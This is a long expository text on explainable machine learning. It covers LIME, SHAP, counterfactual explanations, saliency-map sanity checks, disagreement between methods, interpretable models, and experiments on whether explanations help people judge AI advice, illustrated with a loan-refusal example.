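The best-known methods for producing post hoc explanations are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. LIME and SHAP perform feature attribution, which means they assign a number to each *feature*, an input such as the length of an applicant's credit history, to show how much it influenced the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. All three can work by querying the model alone, so engineers can apply them to a model that nobody understands.

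### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to the one being explained. LIME approximates that local behaviour in five steps.

1. Split the input into components that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the answers on a form.
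2. Make many variants of the input, each without some randomly chosen components.
3. Run the variants through the model and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g with the lowest value of

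L + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the original model, x the input, z one of the variants and z′ the list of components that z still contains. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. D is a distance, and σ sets how slowly the weights fall as the variants get further from x.

LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to expect the classifier to fail on posts from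 other sources.

The explanation also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the lender's score rises steeply over the first two years of credit history and then levels off. For an applicant with one year of history, a small σ gives credit history a large coefficient, while a large σ shrinks the coefficient by bringing in variants from the flat part of the curve. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. But engineers can measure how well the simple model fits the variants and report a poor fit alongside the explanation.

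### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per feature. They set three conditions for these numbers. The numbers and the base value must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its number must not fall. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members, meet all three conditions. SHAP is a family of techniques for estimating them.

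The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when i also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result is the average change in the expected score from revealing i, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

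Suppose the model uses only credit history and postcode. The refused applicant's approval score is 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.3 with credit history alone, 0.4 with postcode alone and 0.1 with both. The two features can be added in two orders, and each order gets half the weight.

| Order in which the features become known | Change from credit history | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history first | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
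| Postcode first | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The contributions add up to −0.4, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. Credit history alone subtracts 0.2 and postcode alone subtracts 0.1. The remaining 0.1 comes from their combination, and the formula splits it evenly between them. The even split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model shows that half of the combined effect belongs to postcode.

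The four starting scores also depend on an assumption about what an "unknown" postcode means, because a lending model needs an entry in every field. Lundberg and Lee define the expected score as the average over people who share the known features. Because this is hard to compute, they often assume that the features are independent and average over everyone. If short credit histories are common in the applicant's postcode, the two averages differ, so the same model can yield two different sets of contributions. The number of combinations of known features also doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so general-purpose software estimates the contributions from samples.

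### What the contributions leave open

The contributions describe an applicant's score, but the lender's decision also depends on its cut-off, which is not in the formula. An applicant who sees −0.25 for credit history and −0.15 for postcode would probably conclude that claim 1 is true and that the lender refused her mainly because of her short credit history, but the contributions alone don't establish that.

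Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.25 or more. Given her credit history, the average score over the possible postcodes is 0.3, so at least one postcode must give a score of 0.3 or higher, and the lender would have approved her there. By the same reasoning, the figure of 0.4 means that some other credit history would have won her approval at her present address. Since either change would have reversed the decision, claim 1 is incomplete at best, and claim 3, that changing the postcode alone never changes a decision, is false. If the cut-off is instead 0.5, the SHAP report is the same, but possibly no postcode would have won her approval, so claim 3 could be true.

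A contribution of zero for the postcode would not prove claim 3 either. In a modified version of the example, the score is 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.3 with credit history alone, 0.6 with postcode alone and 0.2 with both. Learning the postcode raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. With a cut-off of 0.25, the lender refuses her at 0.2 but would approve someone with the same credit history whose postcode gives a score of 0.3. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists first among common misreadings the belief that a zero means the feature is irrelevant.

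### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have approved the loan if he earned £45,000. They believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals as explanations a company could give without revealing how its model works. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in its 2025 ruling on credit scores.

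To find a counterfactual, an engineer keeps the model f fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

The first part penalises a score that misses the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the real application x. The engineer raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

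where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k typically varies in the data. This distance tends to favour large changes to a few features over small changes to many, so the result is easier to put into a sentence.

Which change counts as smallest therefore depends on who else is in the data. Suppose two more years of credit history would reverse the refusal, and so would cutting the debt ratio by eight percentage points. If credit histories typically vary by four years and debt ratios by ten points, the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, and the lender tells the applicant about her credit history. If credit histories typically vary by only two years, the distances are 1.0 and 0.8, and the lender tells her about her debt ratio instead.

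A poor choice of distance can also give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Even this small network had 941 weights, too many for anyone to follow. When they used a plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student can have. Dividing by each feature's spread produced believable values.

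The same experiment bears on claim 3. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race, but those for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. Claim 3 could therefore be false even if the lender sent out a thousand counterfactuals and none mentioned a postcode.

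A counterfactual has an advantage over a list of contributions, because anyone with query access can submit the altered application and see whether the decision changes. A counterfactual that passes this test can still be useless, for instance if it requires the applicant to be ten years older. It also describes the model rather than the world, so an applicant who makes the suggested change may get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay.

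### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers have looked for indirect tests of whether explanations are faithful, since there is no known right answer to compare them against. A well-known early test examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

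An edge detector traces the outline of a bird without using a classifier, so a saliency map that traces the same outline, however convincing it looks, may not depend on the classifier it is meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this dependence in two ways. In one test, they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new classifier until it had memorised over 95% of them. This classifier could only guess on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

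Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the classifier the researchers randomised. Two other methods had mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

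*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed a weakness in the test, which is that its result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A picture with one obvious object may leave little room for two maps to differ.

Researchers still use the 2018 test, sometimes to support claims it can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and the paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A large change shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map could still describe them wrongly.

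### When methods disagree

Checking one explanation method with a second can produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against refusal.

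The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. Suppose LIME lists credit history, debt ratio and income as the top three features, while SHAP lists credit history, postcode and debt ratio. Two of the three features match, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only credit history holds the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 1/3.

For a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, the sentencing tool in the *Loomis* case, ten of the fifteen pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it has twenty features while the COMPAS data has seven. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided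 into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a gradient and a Shapley value measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way. The paper also summarises a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness, so better engineering will not remove the conflict between them. A refused applicant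 does not know which quantity the lender's tool measured, because the notice she receives refers only to "reasons".

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that several methods may give the same wrong explanation. They would count agreement as support only if each method had first given consistent results across related cases.

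### Newer tests of faithfulness

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested explanations without a known correct answer by checking whether they fit the model's behaviour. If a method rates one feature as more important than another, a small change to the first should change the prediction more. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. From each group they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. They then tested SHAP and LIME on these models, with the following failure rates.

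| What went wrong | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-rated feature failed to move the prediction more than the lowest-rated one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| A feature rated irrelevant affected the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The two largest scores were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

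Both methods did far better than random scores, so they provide information about the model. The order of the features was more reliable than the sizes of the scores, so a lender has weak grounds for telling an applicant that her credit history counted "twice as much" as her debts.

Some of these failures follow from what SHAP measures. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with an average debt ratio therefore has a contribution of zero from that feature, even if a small change in the ratio would change her score a lot. The zero is correct by SHAP's definition, but it misleads an applicant who wants to know what to change.

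LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 wine models. SHAP's top features varied more, but in about seven out of ten cases where it gave two models different top features, the models' behaviour did not differ in a corresponding way. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the explanation method, and they leave open whether LIME's uniformity does too.

Results for language models are weaker still. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. The importance scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects. Whether SHAP rated a feature as pushing the output up or down had no significant relation to the feature's measured effect.

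For some kinds of model, one can apply a stricter standard, under which an explanation is correct only if the features it names guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. By this standard, "short credit history" explains the refusal only if the lender would refuse everyone with so short a history, which is a much stronger claim than most lenders would want to make. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used formal reasoning about the models to score LIME, SHAP and a third method, Anchor, and on most datasets none was correct every time. SHAP did best, with more than 80% correct on most datasets when the test accounted for known relationships in the data. Explanations that meet this standard can also be too long to read.

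These tests all assume that whoever supplies the explanation is trying to be accurate, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Models that need no separate explanation

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself, so anything simpler must be wrong in some cases. An applicant judged by the model cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in hers. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the explanation method LIME, agree that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

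A generalized additive model shows what Rudin's alternative offers. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(credit history) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(postcode).

Anyone can plot the three curves. If the postcode curve is flat, claim 3 is true for every possible application, and no testing is needed. If it isn't flat, the plot shows the largest difference a postcode can make to a score. Features do not interact in this formula, so there is no combined effect to divide between them. But as Bordt and colleagues note, inspecting the curves will not reveal whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use.

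The usual objection to interpretable models is that they predict less well. *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, a paper on medical uses of machine learning, says that they often perform poorly because they are less expressive. The house-price and wine experiments partly support this. The 85 candidates for each task included linear models, but no linear model came within 15% of the lowest error. On house prices, every model that did was a form of boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. But the candidates included no single small tree and no generalized additive model of the kind Rudin's side would propose. The experiments therefore show how much accuracy linear models lost on two datasets, and provide little evidence about lending.

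There is also reason to expect good simple models in some fields, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, describe work by Semenova and colleagues that uses the size of this group of models to estimate the chance of finding a simple model that is as good as the best. Credit may well be such a field, since Lipton reported that FICO uses logistic regression for its scores. A lender can find out whether this holds for its own data by training a simple model and a black box on the same past loans and comparing their errors. A lender that has never done this has no basis for saying that accuracy requires a black box.

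The case for interpretable models is much harder to make for images and language. Unlike a credit history, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable weight for each pixel explains nothing. A model designed to report which patches of a picture influenced its output still doesn't show how it interpreted them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, gives the example of a map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but provides no information about risk or diagnosis. The paper favors interpretable models where they are feasible, but accepts that large language models have no known interpretable design and that post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Language models can also write accounts of their own reasoning, but those need checking too.

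The distinction between transparent and opaque models is also unclear. Biecek and Samek argue that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that calling a model "transparent" creates an illusion that it is correct and unbiased. They add that Rudin's criticism applies to explanations that justify a model to the people it affects, not to those that help experts find its faults.

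### The dispute over foundations

By 2026 the argument had moved from particular methods to the whole field. In a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues called on researchers to put definitions and evaluation standards ahead of new methods. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample. About 77% of the papers proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% tested explanations on people.

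They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. More than half had picked their method because it was easy to use. Yet 76% said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. This could mean that the tools work or that users cannot tell whether they do, and the survey can't show which. People who liked the tools may also have been more likely to respond.

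Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory trailing behind. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, while explainability has no comparable measure. Srinivas, a co-author, went further in a blog post, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), asking whether explainability tools let anyone do something new that would otherwise be hard, and answering, "I'm not sure."

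*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes a more technical objection, that explanation methods can mark a feature as important even when it is unrelated to the target. For example, a model might have to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two, which gives Y exactly. It gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, but uses X₂ only to cancel the noise in X₁. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to such a feature, and so can the weights of a simple linear model. Tests that remove a feature and measure the drop in accuracy have the same flaw, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse.

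Whether an explanation of a lending model is correct depends on what the regulator wants to know. If employers in the capital paid everyone an extra £5,000 for rent, which had no bearing on repayment, a good model would subtract £5,000 from incomes at postcodes there. An attribution method would then show that those postcodes lower the score. A regulator might conclude that the model treats people in the capital as bad risks, when it is only correcting their incomes. The attribution would still be right about the model, and it would be relevant to claim 3, because changing the postcode on the form without changing the income would change the score.

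Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define each problem formally, design a method for it, and then test the method on artificial data with a known right answer. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that real systems also have a right answer, in the causal model that governs them, although it is hard to find.

Biecek and Samek argue that, outside tightly controlled settings, there is no one true explanation of a decision, since several may be equally valid. They want experts to use many methods side by side to examine a model, find its bugs and learn from it, and they think the demand for simple public explanations has held this work back. The newsgroup classifier supports their view. LIME's list of odd words did not have to be exactly right, because the researchers could check the training data. A misleading attribution wastes a developer's afternoon, but an applicant who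 gets one in a refusal notice may receive no other explanation, so the defence of explanations as leads for experts does not apply to her.

Bordt and colleagues defend explanations on more modest terms, as statistics. An explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as an average reduces a long list of numbers to one. An average doesn't have to be the one true summary of a set of incomes to be useful, as long as people know which questions it answers. Counterfactuals meet this standard because they show what would have to change. Most attribution methods don't, because they are all presented as measuring importance but give different results. Lundberg and Lee's proof of uniqueness doesn't solve this problem for SHAP, because it applies only after someone has decided how to fill in the unknown features. Bordt and colleagues also advise against using explanations to judge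 fairness when direct measures of fairness exist, which for claim 2 means comparing approval rates.

These authors all want explanations to answer specific questions, so they agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ more sharply over benchmarks, the shared tests by which a field measures progress. Srinivas hopes for a benchmark that would do for explainability what the ImageNet competition did for image recognition. Bordt and colleagues doubt that a benchmark can give an explanation its meaning, and they compare the idea to holding a contest between the mean and the median. They have the better argument in the lender's case, because a high benchmark score for the lender's explanation tool would not tell the applicant what "because" means in claim 1.

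## Whether explanations help people check a decision, and the argument for testing instead

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone make a better decision. A loan officer who sees a model's score and the reasons for it still has to judge whether to follow the model. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on this kind of judgement, and in most of them explanations helped little or not at all. Some researchers therefore want regulators to stop asking for explanations of opaque models and ask instead for evidence that the models work.

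### Answers that a person can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their theory covers cases in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, and leaves aside other uses of explanations, such as debugging and audits. They judge success by *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

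The main example is a maze. An AI reports that the maze has a way through, and highlights the path. Finding a path can take a long search, but a person can easily trace the highlighted one to see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, she ignores it and solves the maze herself, so she can gain from the AI's help even if it makes more mistakes than she does. The check can only confirm the AI's answer, because a bad path does not prove that the maze has no good one. Some questions can't be checked this way. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away.

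A list of weights doesn't give a loan officer a line of reasoning she can check. Suppose the lender's explanation tool reports −0.25 for the applicant's credit history and −0.15 for the applicant's postcode. Both figures may be faithful to the model without showing whether the applicant would repay, which is what the officer wants to know. Nothing on the application form could show that either, because, as Fok and Weld point out, two borrowers may submit identical applications and get the same prediction, and then one repays while the other defaults.

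The officer is checking a prediction about the applicant, whereas the lender's four claims are about its model and its decisions. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for the officer's purpose, since a correct path through a maze is just as useful if the AI found it by some other method. But claim 1, that the model refused the applicant because of her short credit history, is true only if it faithfully describes how the model reached its decision.

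An explanation might still help the officer by exposing a bad reason. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch.

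Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and none of these showed complementary performance that could be attributed to the explanation. In the other five, which involved mazes and answering questions, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and all five achieved complementary performance. Such a clean split calls for some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. A fairer test would classify the tasks before running the experiments.

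### Experiments with AI advice

Several early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. People would have done better if they had copied the AI's answers, so the explanations may have raised scores just by persuading them to defer to the AI.

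Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), including Fok and Weld, removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, most explanations were highlights chosen by LIME. Participants earned more for correct answers. After screening, each group had about 100 people.

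On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind its answer reached 88%, which is not a significant difference. On the book reviews and logic questions, the AI also helped, but explanations added no significant improvement. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, though not on the book reviews, where many of its mistakes were easy to spot. One of the researchers also chose highlights for the reviews by hand, and these did not significantly improve accuracy either, so the lack of improvement was not due only to LIME.

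Showing people the AI's confidence was a strong alternative to explanations, because they could already use it to judge when to be careful. So a lender that wants its officers to catch bad loan refusals might do better to show them how uncertain each score is than to list reasons for it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested models that need no separate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were identical for the apartments that the researchers compared across all versions, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

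People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw either formula, including the figure for bathrooms, were worse at correcting this mistake and stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no formula.

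Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In their last experiment, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimates before seeing it. A lender could copy both measures cheaply by flagging unusual applications and having officers record a view before they see the score.

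These results weaken one argument for interpretable models, which is that users will notice the models' mistakes. They matter less for audits, because an auditor can study a formula for days, while the participants were members of the public who spent a short time on each apartment.

### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians rather than online volunteers. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 US states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately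 biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

The models' biases were crude. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heat maps marked body fat, one of the researchers told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the models' predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

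| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore be anything from a small harm to a modest benefit. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

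A heat map over the bones is arguably a poor way to tell a busy doctor that a model is relying on age. A written warning such as "this model calls nearly everyone over 80 a pneumonia case" might have worked better, but the trial did not test one. Healthcare Dive reported that the researchers also thought clinicians' limited knowledge of AI might have been an obstacle. That would be a reason to train clinicians, but a regulator that relies on explanations as a safeguard has to consider the clinicians who use the tools now.

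### What the pooled results show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. AI with explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help. The gain over the same kind of AI without explanations, in studies with 7,706 participants, was only 0.09 standard deviations. With a gain that small, an average participant with explanations would do better than about 54% of those given the AI alone.

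Even this may be an overestimate, because gains were larger in studies with a high risk of bias. Those studies found an average improvement of 0.28, while studies with a low risk found 0.05, which was not significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The gains did not differ significantly between lists of influential features, counterfactuals and similar past cases. Results varied a good deal between studies, as Fok and Weld's theory would predict, but Haag did not sort the tasks by whether people could check the answer, so the analysis doesn't test the theory.

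More recent work with specialists fits the average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. One exception is *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of radiology reports in which members of the public made more accurate decisions when they had explanations.

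Most of these experiments are also too short to show whether people learn from explanations over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned how their decisions had turned out. None compared people who got this feedback with people who did not. A loan officer who works with a model for years might learn which of its explanations to distrust, but she can't find out whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

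### The case for validation

If explanations rarely help users catch a model's mistakes, regulators could instead demand better evidence of how often it makes them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this argument about medicine in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They wrote that, for decisions about individual patients, it was a "false hope" that current explanation methods would create trust, reveal how a model decides or reduce bias. They recommended rigorously validating models both internally, on cases from the source of the training data, and externally, on cases from elsewhere. They also advised against requiring models to be explainable before clinics can use them.

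In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued that explanations can do harm. A doctor who reads a post hoc explanation may gain only "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. Such explanations could also mislead people investigating a mistake. Babic and colleagues wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require more clinical trials of how AI devices perform when their intended users operate them. At the time, the agency cleared most such devices, usually without a trial, because they were substantially equivalent to something already on the market.

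*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose several dozen authors include Ghassemi, extends the argument beyond medicine. It proposes that communities of qualified experts test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. Users would then rely on the certificate, much as they rely on other professional judgements, without needing to understand the model. Researchers would still study how models work, but as a scientific project separate from the decision to use them.

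Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explanations of complex models face a paradox, because users can't follow an accurate explanation, and making it simple enough to follow omits or misstates what the model does. This is true of attempts to explain a whole model, but they overlook that an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "The model would have approved you with three years of credit history" describes very little of the lender's model, yet can be easy to understand and exactly true.

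### The comparison with drugs

Supporters of validation often compare AI models to drugs. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust a drug because the FDA approved it and other experts examined it.

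Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that medicine does not treat all its tools the way it treats drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because an operator needs to understand how they can fail. Medicine accepts some drugs with unknown mechanisms, but that doesn't make ignorance desirable, and researchers would still like to know why those drugs work.

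An approved tablet has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but a model's performance depends on the scanners, forms and record-keeping habits that supply its inputs, which vary from one hospital or bank to another. The developer can also change the model after the test, so the comparison with drugs relies on something like claim 4, that the model in use is the one the auditor examined.

### Populations that nobody tested

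Validation shows how a model performs on the cases in the test. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on medical images, notes that models often rely on irrelevant parts of a picture that happened to appear alongside a disease in the training data. This makes the models look better than they are until someone tests them on data from elsewhere. Clinical trials have a similar weakness. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon become outdated.

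A model for predicting deaths in intensive care shows how inspection can help. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, its developers gave it many unselected variables from hospital records. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was among the strong predictors of imminent death. The association is real, so using it would have improved the model's score in a test on more records from the same hospital. But if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the model could misjudge patients' chances, and doctors might act too late.

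External validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues already ask for, could expose this fault if the second hospital handled such visits differently. Otherwise, the model would pass again. Inspecting the model makes validation more efficient because it shows testers what to vary next. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

This reply works for developers and auditors, who have time to investigate a suspicious feature, but it does not show that a doctor treating a patient needs an explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment saw heat maps that highlighted bones and fat, and the maps did not significantly help them. Cinà and colleagues hope that explanations will work better with health records, where each entry has a clear meaning, than with images. But Fok and Weld list many studies of this kind of data, on income, reoffending,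 lending and sepsis treatment, and explanations did not produce complementary performance in any of them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. A warning that the developers never tested the model on similar patients would help doctors know this without explaining the prediction.

### Right answers for bad reasons

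Afroogh and colleagues write that if a system were always right, it would need no explanation. That holds if accuracy is all that matters, but a lending model could predict repayment perfectly while using the borrower's postcode. This would make claim 3 false and might expose the lender to a discrimination case. A report on the model's accuracy would not reveal the use of postcodes, however many borrowers it covered.

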